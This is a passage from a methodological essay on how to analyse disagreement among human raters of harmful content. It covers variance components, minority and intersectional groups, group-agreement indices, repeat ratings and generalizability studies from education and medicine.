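Ecologists disagree about how strictly to apply the remedy. Oberpriller and colleagues advise starting with a random effect however few groups there are, and switching to fixed effects only if the software estimates a variance of zero. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, likewise found in simulations that having few groups did little harm to the estimates of fixed effects. But both studies concern researchers who want to estimate something else, such as the effect of temperature on plants from several mountains, and only need to account for differences between the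 mountains. When the aim is to measure the differences between groups, fixed contrasts are safer, although they can't predict how a new group would rate.

### Small minorities

Suppose a fraction *p* of raters belongs to a minority whose ratings are *d* points higher than everyone else's. The overall average is then *pd* above the majority's average. Majority raters are *pd* away from it and minority raters are (1 − *p*)*d* away. Averaging the squared distances over all raters gives the variance due to group:

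*variance due to group = p(1 − p)d²*

If the two groups' average ratings differ by 3 points, the variance between groups is 2.25 when the groups are the same size and 0.43 when the minority makes up 5% of the raters. If everything else contributes a variance of 6, the group's share of the total falls from 27% to 7%, even though members of the minority object just as strongly in both cases.

This formula weights groups by how many raters they have. The random group component in the five-part model weights them equally, so a 3-point difference between two groups would give 4.5 in either pool. Readers therefore need to know which weighting a paper's figure uses. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) measures how much the variance between raters shrinks after adding demographic attributes to a model, and reports an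 average reduction of about 5% across eight safety datasets. That figure weights groups by their number of raters, so it could come from small differences between large groups or large differences between a majority and a few people.

In one of Saakyan and colleagues' datasets, 97% of raters come from a single cultural zone. If the other 3% differed from them by 3 points, the difference would contribute a variance of only 0.26. Saakyan and colleagues found no significant effect of culture in this dataset and attributed this to the imbalance. An analyst can avoid hiding such a difference by reporting *d* for each group, with an interval, next to any variance share. The interval for a very small group will be wide, which shows the reader that there is too little data to tell whether the group differs.

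### Intersecting attributes and uneven pools

A model with separate effects for raters' age, gender and ethnicity assumes that the difference between women and men is the same in every ethnic group. If women are more severe than men among White raters and less severe among East Asian raters, the two differences may cancel out, and gender will appear not to matter. Adding an interaction between ethnicity and gender removes this assumption.

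*Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024) compared models with and without such interactions, using both parts of DICES. The models are Bayesian and multilevel, with effects for individual raters and conversations as well as for demographic attributes. Interactions slightly improved the models' predictions of answers left out of the fitting. The log score rose from −47,374 to −47,349, and the share of variance explained by all the effects together stayed at 60.4%. Interactions can matter a good deal to a few small groups while barely changing overall figures like these, because those groups supply few of the answers.

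The authors also describe a term that lets the effect of ethnicity vary by conversation, which is the item-by-group interaction. The models they compare leave it out, so their demographic effects describe severity averaged over conversations. Saakyan and colleagues' main models have the same limitation. A group that finds some items worse than other people do, and other items milder, could show no effect at all in either analysis. (Saakyan and colleagues look for such items separately, with a score for how culturally sensitive each one is.)

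When attributes are correlated in the rater pool, it is hard to tell which one explains a difference. In the crossed part of DICES, 18 of the 25 White raters belong to Generation X or older, while 13 of the 23 Black raters belong to Generation Z. Homan and colleagues estimate that older raters call fewer conversations unsafe. Some of the gap between Black and White raters over the lynching-tree conversation might therefore be due to age. Including both attributes in a model may separate their effects, but the estimates depend heavily on the five White raters from Generation Z and the five oldest Black raters.

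Only two of the White raters are Millennials, too few to give a reliable estimate for their group. Partial pooling pulls each group's estimate toward the overall average, more strongly for smaller groups. Suppose that, as in the invented table, the variance between groups is half the variance between raters within a group, and that each rater has judged so many items that we know their severity almost exactly. A group of *n* raters then has an estimate that keeps *n* ÷ (*n* + 2) of its observed distance from the overall average. The estimate for the 18 older White raters would keep 90% of its distance, and the estimate for the two Millennials would keep half.

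Partial pooling makes estimates more accurate on average, but less accurate for a small group that really is different. If the two Millennials represent millions of people who find a kind of joke deeply harmful, the model will estimate their objection at half its actual strength. The only way to fix this is to collect more ratings from the group.

The amount of pooling also depends on the variance between groups, which is hard to estimate when there are few of them. Combining attributes can help. Two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories make up to 30 combinations, enough to estimate a variance between combinations even though no single attribute has enough levels. With 104 raters, though, each combination would average only three or four people. Homan and colleagues pool the effects of raters and conversations but treat the demographic attributes and their interactions as ordinary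 coefficients.

### Different judgments or different use of the scale

When group B gives P4 a 5 and group A gives it a 1, B may think the conversation is more harmful, or may just use higher numbers for the same opinion. Variance components don't distinguish between these two explanations.

In test design, an exam question shows differential item functioning if pupils of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. The equivalent for harm ratings is to compare raters of equal overall severity. A2 and B1 both average 5, but B1 scores P1 and P4 two points higher than A2 does, and P2 and P3 two points lower. Matching on severity removes any general tendency to give high scores, so the remaining differences are specific to the conversations.

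However, matching can't show whether B1 finds P1 and P4 especially harmful or P2 and P3 especially mild, because the differences that remain always balance out across the items. It also can't show whether B's higher overall average reflects stricter standards or a habit of choosing higher numbers. Settling that requires outside information, such as a few anchor items that both groups are known to see the same way.

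Groups can also differ in how much of the scale they use. If one group spreads its ratings from 2 to 8 and another keeps to 4 to 6, the first will look stricter on harmful conversations and more lenient on harmless ones. That produces an item-by-group component even if both groups put the conversations in the same order. A useful check is whether any stretching of one group's scale would reproduce the other's ratings. In the invented table none would, because A's average is higher for P2 than for P1 and B's is the other way round. (With two raters per group, the reversal could still be chance.)

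The extended Rasch model of Mignemi and colleagues separates a rater's unusual harshness toward a particular case from the rater's use of the scale, which it describes with personal thresholds between the answer categories. An analyst could then see which of the two differs between groups.

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, take an approach that doesn't assume a common scale. They ask how well a group's scores, from 0 to 4, respond to the severity of the harm. This needs a yes/no reference label for each item, which can come from trained experts or from the rest of the crowd. They use two measures:

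- The *monotonic precision area* looks at the items that received each score and finds the proportion that the reference calls unsafe. It is high if this proportion rises with every step up the scale, and the measure penalizes any drop.
- The *weighted recall area* is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one.

A group can do well on the second measure and badly on the first if it separates safe from unsafe items but uses the scores in between almost interchangeably. Standard rank correlations don't detect this. In the paper's data, they closely track the weighted recall area but are only weakly related to the other measure.

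A group's scores depend heavily on whose ratings serve as the reference. Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to DIVE, a dataset of AI-generated images rated by people from 30 demographic groups. Compared with experts, Latino and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision, though they told safe from unsafe about as well as other groups did. When the rest of the crowd supplied the reference, Black groups scored lowest on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective judgment may not reflect how historically marginalized people perceive severity. If so, a low score can mean that a group views harm differently, rather than that it uses the scale badly. They recommend reading the items in question to find out, and warn against using the measures to exclude groups.

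They also criticize item response models, the family that includes the Rasch model, for forcing all raters onto one severity scale and treating their differences as misfit. This objection is fair for a model without group terms. Adding an item-by-group term resolves it for differences between groups, but differences between individuals remain in the residual.

### Group-agreement indices

Another way to look for group differences is to ask whether members of a group agree more with each other than with outsiders. GRASP, the framework of Prabhakaran and colleagues, calculates agreement within a group (in-group cohesion) and agreement between its members and everyone else (cross-group cohesion). The group association index is in-group cohesion divided by cross-group cohesion. A value of 1 means group membership makes no difference, and a value below 1 means members agree more with outsiders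 than with one another.

Each rater supplies hundreds of ratings, so the ratings violate the independence assumption of ordinary significance tests. GRASP therefore uses a permutation test, which shuffles the demographic profiles among the raters, leaves each rater's answers unchanged, recalculates the index and repeats this many times. If few of the values from the shuffled data are as extreme as the real one, the association is unlikely to be due to chance.

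The index mixes the groups' difference in severity with their disagreement about particular conversations, two effects that a variance model separates. For the invented table, using versions of the agreement measures based on squared differences, agreement is 0.36 within each group and 0.20 between them, so the index is 1.8. Subtracting 2 points from all of B's ratings removes only the difference in severity, which raises agreement between the groups to 0.27 and lowers the index to 1.3. Someone who saw only the 1.8 couldn't tell how much of it a simple adjustment would remove.

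Among the ethnicity and gender groups in DICES, White men have the highest index, 1.26. Prabhakaran and colleagues trace their cohesion to a strong preference for "safe", which they chose nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often in the full dataset. This seems to reflect shared leniency more than a shared view of which conversations are harmful.

The index is a ratio, so it can also be large because its denominator is small. Its highest value in D3, 2.2, belongs to raters over 50 from China and culturally related countries. Their agreement with each other is only 0.14, and their agreement with everyone else is 0.06. GRASP makes this problem worse by summarizing each attribute with the highest index among its groups, because the highest of several noisy numbers tends to be an overestimate.

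On the other hand, the index doesn't shrink when a group is a small part of the pool. The 41 people in D3 who described their gender as something other than man or woman have an index of 2.17, though they make up only about 1% of the raters and would barely affect a variance share. The index also works with unordered categories and doesn't assume normal distributions. Saakyan and colleagues prefer multilevel models because agreement methods need many ratings from every combination of attributes, which few datasets have. For a dataset like DICES, which does, GRASP is a good way to find groups worth investigating, and a variance model can then show whether those groups differ in severity or on particular items.

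### What a group average says about its members

Inferring an individual's view from their group's average is the ecological fallacy. B's average rating is 2 points above A's, but A2 and B1 are equally severe. If severity is normally distributed within groups, with the variance estimated above, a random member of A would be more severe than a random member of B about one time in nine. In DICES, 7 of the 23 Black raters did not call the lynching-tree conversation unsafe.

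In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group membership helps to predict individual toxicity ratings. Their baseline was a language model with a separate output layer for each of 5,002 raters, trained on an average of about 22 ratings per rater. They then added layers shared by all members of a group, with groups defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned raters to groups at random. Adding the real groups did not significantly improve predictions compared with the baseline or the random groups. For women, the prediction scores were 62.2 for the baseline, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones.

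This doesn't show that the groups rate alike, because the model had already been given each person's own ratings, which reflect whatever that person shares with their group and much else. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group membership can still be useful for a first guess about someone whose ratings are unknown. They also note that the dataset covers toxicity in general, and they expect group information to help more when the comments are about the groups in question.

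## Separating stable personal judgment from noise

In the invented table, rater B2 gave conversation P2 an 8. Group B's average for P2 and B2's usual severity together predict a 7. B2 may find P2 worse than others in the group do, or may have chosen the wrong number by mistake. Each of the 16 ratings differs from its prediction by one point, and these deviations produce the residual variance of 2.67, the largest component in the table.

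With one rating per rater and item, no analysis can divide that 2.67 into settled opinion and noise, because a model in which all of it is opinion fits the ratings exactly as well as one in which all of it is noise. Adding raters or conversations doesn't help, because each new pair still has only one rating. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about test answers marked right or wrong. From a single answer, the estimated chance of success is either 0 or 1, so an unusual strength on one question can't be distinguished from a lucky guess.

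When a rater's opinions follow a pattern, an analyst can partly separate them from noise without repeat ratings. If rater A2 is unusually hard on jokes about religion, A2's ratings of some of those jokes will help to predict A2's ratings of the others, which random slips couldn't do. An analyst can test for such patterns by holding back some ratings and trying to predict them from the rest. But an opinion about only one conversation doesn't help to predict other ratings, so detecting it requires the same person to rate that conversation again.

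### Adding an occasion facet

Suppose the four raters score the same four conversations again a few weeks later. A rater's settled opinion of a conversation affects both scores equally, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. The noise in the two scores is independent, so the variance of their difference is twice the noise variance. The noise variance is then half the mean squared difference between the first and second ratings.

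If a third of the second ratings were 2 points away from the first and the rest were identical, the mean squared difference would be 1.33 and the noise variance 0.67. The other 2.00 of the residual is then stable personal judgment, an item-by-rater interaction:

| Component | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 2.00 | 25% |
| Group | 0.67 | 8% |
| Rater within group | 1.33 | 17% |
| Item-by-group | 1.33 | 17% |
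| Item-by-rater (stable personal judgment) | 2.00 | 25% |
| Noise | 0.67 | 8% |

The components above imply that, across conversations, a rater's first and second scores correlate at 0.89, scores from two members of the same group at 0.56, and scores from members of different groups at 0.33. If the whole residual were noise, a rater's two scores would correlate at 0.56, no better than scores from two members of the same group. The gap between 0.89 and 0.56 is the evidence that part of the residual is stable personal judgment.

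For yes/no labels, the noise variance is half the share of answers that change when raters judge the same items again. In the earlier panel of ten equally severe raters, the residual variance was 0.20. If 10% of their answers changed, the noise variance would be 0.05, a quarter of the residual. The residual would be entirely noise if 40% changed.

A researcher can estimate the noise variance by repeating only some of the ratings. With 200 pairs of repeated ratings, the 95% interval would run from about 17% below the estimate to 23% above it, assuming the noise is normally distributed and equally large for every rater. The pairs should come from many raters, because some people are more careless than others.

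So far, the second session has differed from the first only by random noise. A full occasion facet allows for three other kinds of difference:

- Everyone may be harsher in the second session.
- One rater may be in a worse mood than before.
- A news event may change how everyone sees one conversation.

*Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, a twin study, fits all three occasion terms as random effects. With the names used here, its R formula would be `rating ~ 1 + (1 | rater) + (1 | item) + (1 | item:rater) + (1 | occasion) + (1 | occasion:rater) + (1 | occasion:item)`. In a study with only one session, these effects are included in other components. A rater's bad mood that day counts as severity, and the effect of the news event counts as a real difference between items.

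### Memory and changes of mind

Raters who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes noise look smaller and personal judgment look more stable than they are. A longer wait between ratings weakens memory but gives people time to change their minds. The calculation counts a change of mind as noise, although neither rating was a mistake.

No interval avoids both problems, but a third session helps tell slips from changes of mind. A rater who slipped in the second session should usually return to the original answer in the third, while one who really changed their mind should keep the new answer.

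Even an expert's labels can change when the expert repeats the task weeks or months later. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The reader did this three times, with five weeks to ten months between runs. Cohen's kappa for the labels was only 0.17 to 0.29 between runs, even though the reader had invented the scheme. The segment boundaries were more stable, at 0.47 to 0.73. A study of one person doing an unusual task reveals little about raters in general, but it does show that a careful rater can't be assumed to be consistent.

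In the same study, three families of language models had label kappas of 0.50 to 0.85. Shvets acknowledges that comparing them directly with the human would be unfair because their runs were almost simultaneous. Memory is less of a problem with language models, since each run can start in a fresh session without the earlier answers.

### Shared and private judgment

The best-developed studies with repeat ratings are about beauty. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once more*, ran three experiments on facial attractiveness and concluded that private taste is about as powerful as shared taste. The method comes from generalizability theory. People rate the same faces twice, and the analyst computes a beholder index:

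*private share = item-by-rater variance ÷ (item-by-rater variance + item variance)*

The index compares only the stable parts of the judgments, so its formula leaves out noise. A second version adds rater variance to both the numerator and denominator, for researchers who think that someone who gives high scores throughout really finds the faces more attractive.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied this method to 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces. Their raters were 95 women, who came back a week later to rate everything again. About half of them rated by their own taste, with these results:

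| Source | Artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Item-by-rater | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Rater | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Session and its interactions | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| Private share, without rater variance | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Private share, with rater variance | 0.79 | 0.44 |

With only one session, stable judgment would have made up 67% of the residual for artworks and 59% for faces, so treating the residual as noise would have been mostly wrong.

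Leder and colleagues asked the other women to guess what people in general would like. The private share, excluding rater variance, fell to 0.68 for artworks and 0.27 for faces. The wording of the question therefore affects how much personal judgment researchers find.

Researchers can also estimate the private share from correlations. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, the same person's two judgments of an unfamiliar face's gender correlated at 0.87, and different people's judgments correlated at 0.79. For dominance, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37. Under the variance model, dividing the second correlation by the first gives the shared part of stable judgment, about 91% for gender and 60% for dominance, and the remainder is the private share.

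A much larger 2015 study by Germine and others drew on 35,000 volunteers who visited a website. According to PRI's *The science is in* (2015), 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of fraternal twins judged 200 faces. Identical twins still found different faces attractive, which Germine attributes largely to personal history. Wilmer, another of the researchers, says in Wellesley College's *New Study Shows Opinions About Beauty Are Shaped By Past Experiences* that 50% of two typical people's preferences did not overlap.

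That 50% resembles Hönekopp's result, but the two aren't directly comparable because Germine's index squares the correlations before dividing them. Squaring makes judgments look more private. For the dominance ratings above, it would lower the shared part from 60% to 36%.

The private share also depends on what people judge and how they answer. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* found that shared judgment outweighs private judgment for simple traits such as masculinity, but not for complex ones such as trustworthiness, where private judgment is larger. Yes/no answers and more varied faces increased the shared part. Judging harm is probably more like judging trustworthiness than masculinity. But a dataset that mixes friendly greetings with death threats would still have a large shared part, and the same raters would seem much more idiosyncratic on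 a set of borderline jokes.

Another limitation of the beholder index for harm ratings is that it has no term for groups. In the invented table, the private share is 0.38 if item-by-group variance counts as shared and 0.63 if it counts as private.

### Few repeats for harm

Harm datasets seldom include the repeat ratings needed for any of these calculations. Even in DICES, which has an unusually large crossed panel, each rater judged each conversation only once. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection (2021)* reports no earlier hate-speech annotation that checked whether annotators were consistent with themselves.

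The paper argues that checking raters' self-consistency is especially valuable for subjective tasks. People needn't agree about the best flavour of ice cream, but each person should name the same favourite when asked again. Judging hate speech falls between a question of taste and one with a single right answer, so self-consistency helps to distinguish poor work from honest disagreement.

Five years later, Shvets still says that researchers measure self-agreement far more rarely than agreement between people. For most harm datasets, then, any split of the residual into stable judgment and noise, like the 2.00 and 0.67 above, is an assumption. The studies of faces and art show that the stable part can be large, but they don't give a figure for harm.

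### Self-review and the question of whose truth

Researchers can ask annotators to review their earlier answers instead of asking the same question again. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs of statements by whether the first statement made the second true, made it false or did neither, and explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the annotators saw all the explanations without names and marked whether each one made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if everyone who gave it later rejected their own explanation.

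Annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations, or 89%. Removing those they had rejected raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Slips therefore seem to explain some of the disagreement, but much of it remained. (The items came from a set on which earlier annotators had already disagreed.)

Self-review differs from rating an item afresh because seeing an old explanation can remind people why they gave the label, which encourages them to endorse it. These annotators also saw their colleagues' explanations and may have found some of them persuasive. In one item, the first statement was that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second was that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction and later rejected their own explanation, although two of the other three annotators accepted it. The annotator may have noticed a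 slip or changed their mind.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement*, by Chew, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter, uses this dataset to ask whether annotators are aiming at the same answer. Under *shared truth*, each item has one correct label, and every departure from it is an error. Under *individual truth*, each annotator has a correct label of their own:

*annotator's truth for an item = shared interpretation of the item + annotator's stable deviation*

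That deviation corresponds to stable personal judgment in the worked table. Distraction is still noise under individual truth because it makes annotators miss the label they themselves would endorse.

To find out which account fits, the paper models whether one annotator (the judge) accepts the label and explanation that an annotator (the labeler) gave:

*log-odds of acceptance = overall level + labeler effect + judge effect + item effect + labeler-by-judge effect*

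The last effect is positive if a judge accepts a particular labeler's work more often than the other terms predict. The two accounts predict different patterns of variance:

| Source | Under shared truth | Under individual truth | VariErr estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Dominant | Small | 0.94 |
| Labeler | Small | Large | 0.02 |
| Judge | Small | Can be large | 1.16 |
| Labeler-by-judge | Small | Large | 0.23 |

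The paper concludes that individual truth describes the task better. These estimates only weakly support that conclusion, because the labeler and labeler-by-judge variances are both well below the item variance. The largest component is the judge variance, which reflects differences in severity. A lenient judge accepts more of everyone's explanations but doesn't necessarily view any particular item differently.

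The labeler-by-judge effect shows whether two people tend to agree across the whole dataset, which isn't quite the personal judgment we want to measure. Detecting one person's unusual view of a particular item would require an item-by-judge term, which the data might support because each judge reviewed about four explanations per item. Some of the 0.23 could also come from annotators favouring their own explanations, since the labeler and judge are the same person in 4 of the 16 pairs. The paper also warns that two people may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

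Two further models in the paper predict errors. In one, an error is a departure from the consensus label, and the variance is 0.55 between items and 0.09 between annotators. In the other, an error is an annotator's rejection of their own explanation, and the variance is close to zero between items and 1.41 between annotators. Some annotators therefore reject their own explanations much more often than others, which could reflect carelessness or self-criticism as easily as different ideas of the truth.

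The consensus model also has a variance of 0.05 between "trials". The two trials are two ways of scoring the same annotation, one of which takes the later review into account. Nobody labeled the items a second time, so this variance does not measure noise between occasions.

Four annotators are too few for firm conclusions about people in general. With three degrees of freedom, a 95% interval for a variance between annotators would run from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it, under the assumptions used earlier for three raters. The annotators also judged whether one statement follows from another, which is a different task from judging harm. The results therefore neither establish nor rule out individual truth for harm ratings.

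### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use the word much more broadly, to mean any unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. They divide it into three parts. Level noise is variation in average severity between judges. Pattern noise comes from judges' particular reactions to particular cases. Occasion noise, which they treat as a transient part of pattern noise, is variation in the same person's judgments from one time to another.

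In the worked table, level noise is 2.00, the sum of the group and rater components. Stable pattern noise is 3.33, the sum of the item-by-group and item-by-rater components, and occasion noise is 0.67. Together, the three make up 75% of the variance. Under the narrower meaning used so far, noise is 8% of the variance.

Raters can disagree consistently because they weight information differently. Hall and Oppenheimer (2015), in *Error Parsing*, divide errors of judgment into noise, inconsistency and the weighting of cues, meaning how much each piece of information counts. One rater might give most weight to slurs and another to the speaker's apparent intent. Both could repeat their own ratings exactly and still disagree about the same conversations. Calling either rater's weighting an error requires a correct answer to compare it with.

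The broad definition suits decisions that ought to be uniform. If two people post the same sentence on a platform with one written policy, whether the platform removes it shouldn't depend on which reviewer happens to see it, however settled the reviewers' opinions are. The definition is a poor fit when a developer wants to know how many people would object to a chatbot's reply. (Whether stable differences between raters should influence a safety label is a question of validity.)

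## What rating studies in education and medicine found

In the early 1990s, several American states were trying out hands-on tests in place of multiple-choice questions. Researchers worried at first that raters would score such complex work inconsistently, but *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) found that the choice of task was a much bigger source of error than the choice of rater.

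In one of the five datasets, 120 California pupils visited five stations to do tasks such as testing which materials conduct electricity and investigating why the fish in a lake were dying. Three raters scored every pupil's written answers to every task. The other datasets covered further science experiments, mathematics problems, and the work of US marines and Navy machinists. Examiners watched these service members do tasks such as setting up a helicopter landing zone. In all five datasets, the people tested were the object of measurement, and the design crossed them with tasks and raters.

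| Dataset | Person-by-task share of variance | Generalizability coefficient, one task and one rater | Tasks needed for about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science experiments | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Mathematics | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinists | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marines | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

A large person-by-task component means that different people do well on different tasks. One pupil might succeed with the rocks and fail with the leaves, while another does the reverse. The components involving rater severity or raters' reactions to particular people were zero or negligible in every dataset. In the California data, the components imply that unlimited raters scoring one task would raise the coefficient from 0.32 to only about 0.38, whereas one rater scoring two tasks would raise it from 0.32 to 0.48.

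Raters mattered so little partly because the scoring required little judgment. The military examiners, for instance, marked each step of a task right or wrong. Shavelson and colleagues also define their universe of raters as "all possible individuals who could be trained to score performance reliably". That definition would exclude anyone who kept disagreeing after training, so it partly builds in a small rater component.

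The task component is harder to interpret than it looks in the table, because most of these people did each task only once. When 26 pupils repeated two science experiments in May and October, 32% of the variance came from a stable pupil-by-task interaction and 59% from an interaction that also changed with the occasion. Cronbach, Linn, Brennan and Haertel later objected that studies with a single occasion can't separate the two, and *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* takes up this objection. It matters more for explaining the variance than for deciding how many tasks to use, since adding tasks averages out both interactions.

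### Classroom observation

Judging a lesson leaves more to the rater. Hill, Charalambous and Kraft (2012), in *When Rater Reliability Is Not Enough*, tested an instrument for scoring mathematics teaching. Nine raters watched videos of eight teachers, with three lessons per teacher, and scored every 7.5-minute segment as low, medium or high on a list of features. Raters were crossed with lessons, and lessons were nested in teachers because no two teachers taught the same lesson. These are the variance shares for the three main scores:

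| Source | Richness of the mathematics | Errors and imprecision | Student participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43% | 32% | 33% |
| Lesson within teacher | 11% | 9% | 7% |
| Rater | 6% | 13% | 29% |
| Teacher-by-rater | 8% | 6% | 0% |
| Residual | 33% | 40% | 31% |

For richness, one rater who watches three lessons gives a generalizability coefficient of 0.66. A fourth lesson would raise this to 0.69 and a second rater would raise it to 0.77, so Hill and colleagues chose three lessons and two raters. However, the second rater has to watch all three lessons, which makes six viewings instead of the four needed when one rater watches a fourth lesson. With four viewings, two raters and two lessons give 0.71 and one rater and four lessons give 0.69, so adding a rater and adding lessons raise the coefficient by about the same amount per viewing.

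How the scores are used made more difference. For student participation, three lessons and two raters give a coefficient of 0.81 if a district only wants to rank its teachers. If it wants to hold them to a fixed standard, such as a tenure requirement, the dependability coefficient is 0.60, because raters differed so much in severity. Raising it to 0.81 would take at least three more raters per lesson and three more lessons per teacher.

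Hill and colleagues compared these results with simple percent agreement, for which 80% is a common target. Raters agreed 85% of the time about major mathematical errors and 83% of the time about whether the teacher developed generalizations. Yet teachers accounted for only 13% of the variance in the scores for errors and none of it for generalizations. Errors and generalizations were both rare, so most of the agreement probably came from raters marking them absent. Raters agreed only 55% of the time about the teacher's use of mathematical language, but teachers accounted for 42% of the variance in those scores, which made this item the best single measure of richness. Percent agreement on harm labels has the same weakness in datasets where nearly every conversation is harmless.

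Hill and colleagues used the variance components to revise the instrument. They dropped one feature that showed almost no difference between teachers and rewrote another. Rater severity accounted for 21% of the variance in scores for mathematical explanations, and interviews suggested that raters understood the term differently, so the team changed the training. These percentages are rough because the study included only eight teachers.

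*The Reliability of Classroom Observations by School Personnel* (Ho and Kane, 2013) describes a study in Hillsborough County, Florida, in which 129 school administrators and peer observers scored videos of 67 teachers, producing more than 3,000 scores. The study was part of the Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, a three-year study of American teachers. According to the MET project's *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013), one lesson scored by the teacher's own administrator had a reliability of 0.51. Adding a second lesson raised the reliability to 0.58 if the same administrator scored it, and to 0.67 if a different administrator from the school did.

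Adding a new observer helps more than having the same observer score more lessons, because an observer's particular opinion of a teacher carries over from one lesson to the next and doesn't average out. Ho and Kane found that when an observer formed a good or bad impression of a teacher in the first few videos, it tended to linger.

One group of raters can be more reliable than another but less valid. In the same study, administrators saw larger differences between teachers than peer observers did, which made their ratings more reliable. They also scored their own teachers 0.1 points higher on a four-point scale than administrators from other schools did, though both groups ranked the teachers similarly. Brookings' *Evaluating Teachers with Classroom Observations* (2016) nevertheless treats ratings by outside observers as more valid than those by school administrators, and recommends at least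 one visit a year from a trained outsider.

### A high coefficient from a confounded design

Ganimian, Ho and Campos Quintero (2026), in *The Reliability of Classroom Observations and Student Surveys in Non-Research Settings*, collected results from 15 earlier G-studies of teaching. The median reliability of a single observation was 0.38. They then analyzed scores from an Argentine organization that trains new teachers and observes each of them in two practice lessons. The results depended heavily on who did the observing:

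| Observers for the two lessons | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Same peer | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Different peers | 0 | 0.51 |

At first sight, the organization should use the same peer both times. But when one peer scores both of a teacher's lessons, and no other peer scores that teacher, the peer's severity looks exactly like a difference in teaching quality. The 0.75 may therefore include a good deal of disagreement between peers. With two different peers, some of this moves into the variance between lessons, where it counts as error. (The organization didn't assign teachers to these arrangements at random, so the teachers may also have differed.)

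The same thing could happen in a harm dataset if a company had one person label each conversation twice and reported how well the two labels matched. The figure would show that people are consistent with themselves, but not whether someone else would give the same label.

### Clinical examinations and symptom scales

Medical schools often test students with an objective structured clinical examination. Students move from room to room, and in each one they interview an actor playing a patient while a rater scores them. Bloch and Norman (2012), in *Generalizability theory for the perplexed*, report that reliability between raters is usually around 0.7 to 0.8, but reliability between cases is closer to 0.1 to 0.3, so a student who handles chest pain well may still do badly with a frightened parent. Examiners therefore use 10 to 20 rooms, or stations.

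Suppose two raters at the same station correlate at 0.75, and scores from different stations with different raters correlate at 0.20. Leaving aside the difficulty of stations and the severity of raters, which don't affect the ranking if every student meets the same ones, 20% of the variance comes from the students, 55% from student-by-station and 25% from disagreement between raters and noise. A D-study then gives these coefficients:

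| Stations | Raters per station | Ratings per student | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.83 |

Doubling the number of ratings helps about three times as much if the extra raters sit at new stations.

For a symptom scale, such as one for depression, the interview corresponds to the station. A patient may feel worse on some days than others, or tell one clinician things they wouldn't tell another. Having two clinicians score the same recorded interview doesn't capture this variation, but having each conduct their own interview on a different day does. A hospital that wants to know how ill a patient generally is needs separate interviews, or it will overestimate how dependable its scores are. Similarly, raters who agree about one chatbot reply may still have learned little about the chatbot, which could answer the same prompt differently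 next time.

The mix of patients affects the coefficient, just as the mix of items does for harm ratings. A scale that easily separates severely depressed people from healthy people may be poor at distinguishing severely depressed people from one another.

In the Bloch and Norman example most similar to harm rating, patients judge the seriousness of written descriptions of ill health. Differences between patients are error if the researcher wants a score for each description, but they are the result if the researcher wants to know how optimistic each patient is about health.

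### Is disagreement between raters error?

*Seeing the 'Black Box' Differently* (Gingerich, Kogan and colleagues, 2014) reviews research on how doctors assess trainees and sets out three views of why they disagree. One view treats assessors as trainable: they disagree because they haven't learned to apply the criteria in the same way, so better criteria and practice should reduce the disagreement. The confusion over "explanations" in the mathematics study fits this view well, since a change in training is the natural remedy when raters understand a word differently.

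Another view is that assessors are fallible because they rely on first impressions and stereotypes, and judge a trainee partly by comparison with the last one they saw. On this view, training can't remove these habits, so an examination should limit their influence, for example by using many assessors who each see a trainee briefly. The lingering impressions that Ho and Kane found are the sort of effect this view predicts. An impression formed from earlier videos shouldn't affect the score for a new lesson, however experienced the observer is.

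The third view is that differences between assessors can be meaningful. Caring for a patient is complex, and two experts may correctly notice different things about how a trainee does it. One might attend to the diagnosis and the other to how well the patient understood it. Forcing them to agree would then discard information about the trainee, so it is better to collect several opinions and the reasons for them.

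In one round of the Argentine student surveys of teaching, the variance was 0.198 between students of the same teacher and 0.007 between teachers. A teacher may be kind to one student and cold to another, so the two could give different answers about the teacher's kindness and both be accurate. Ganimian and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis treats students as interchangeable even though students' experiences may differ. The average of about 20 students' answers still had a reliability of 0.33 in that round, and the reliability of the averages reached 0.59 to 0.85 during the school year.

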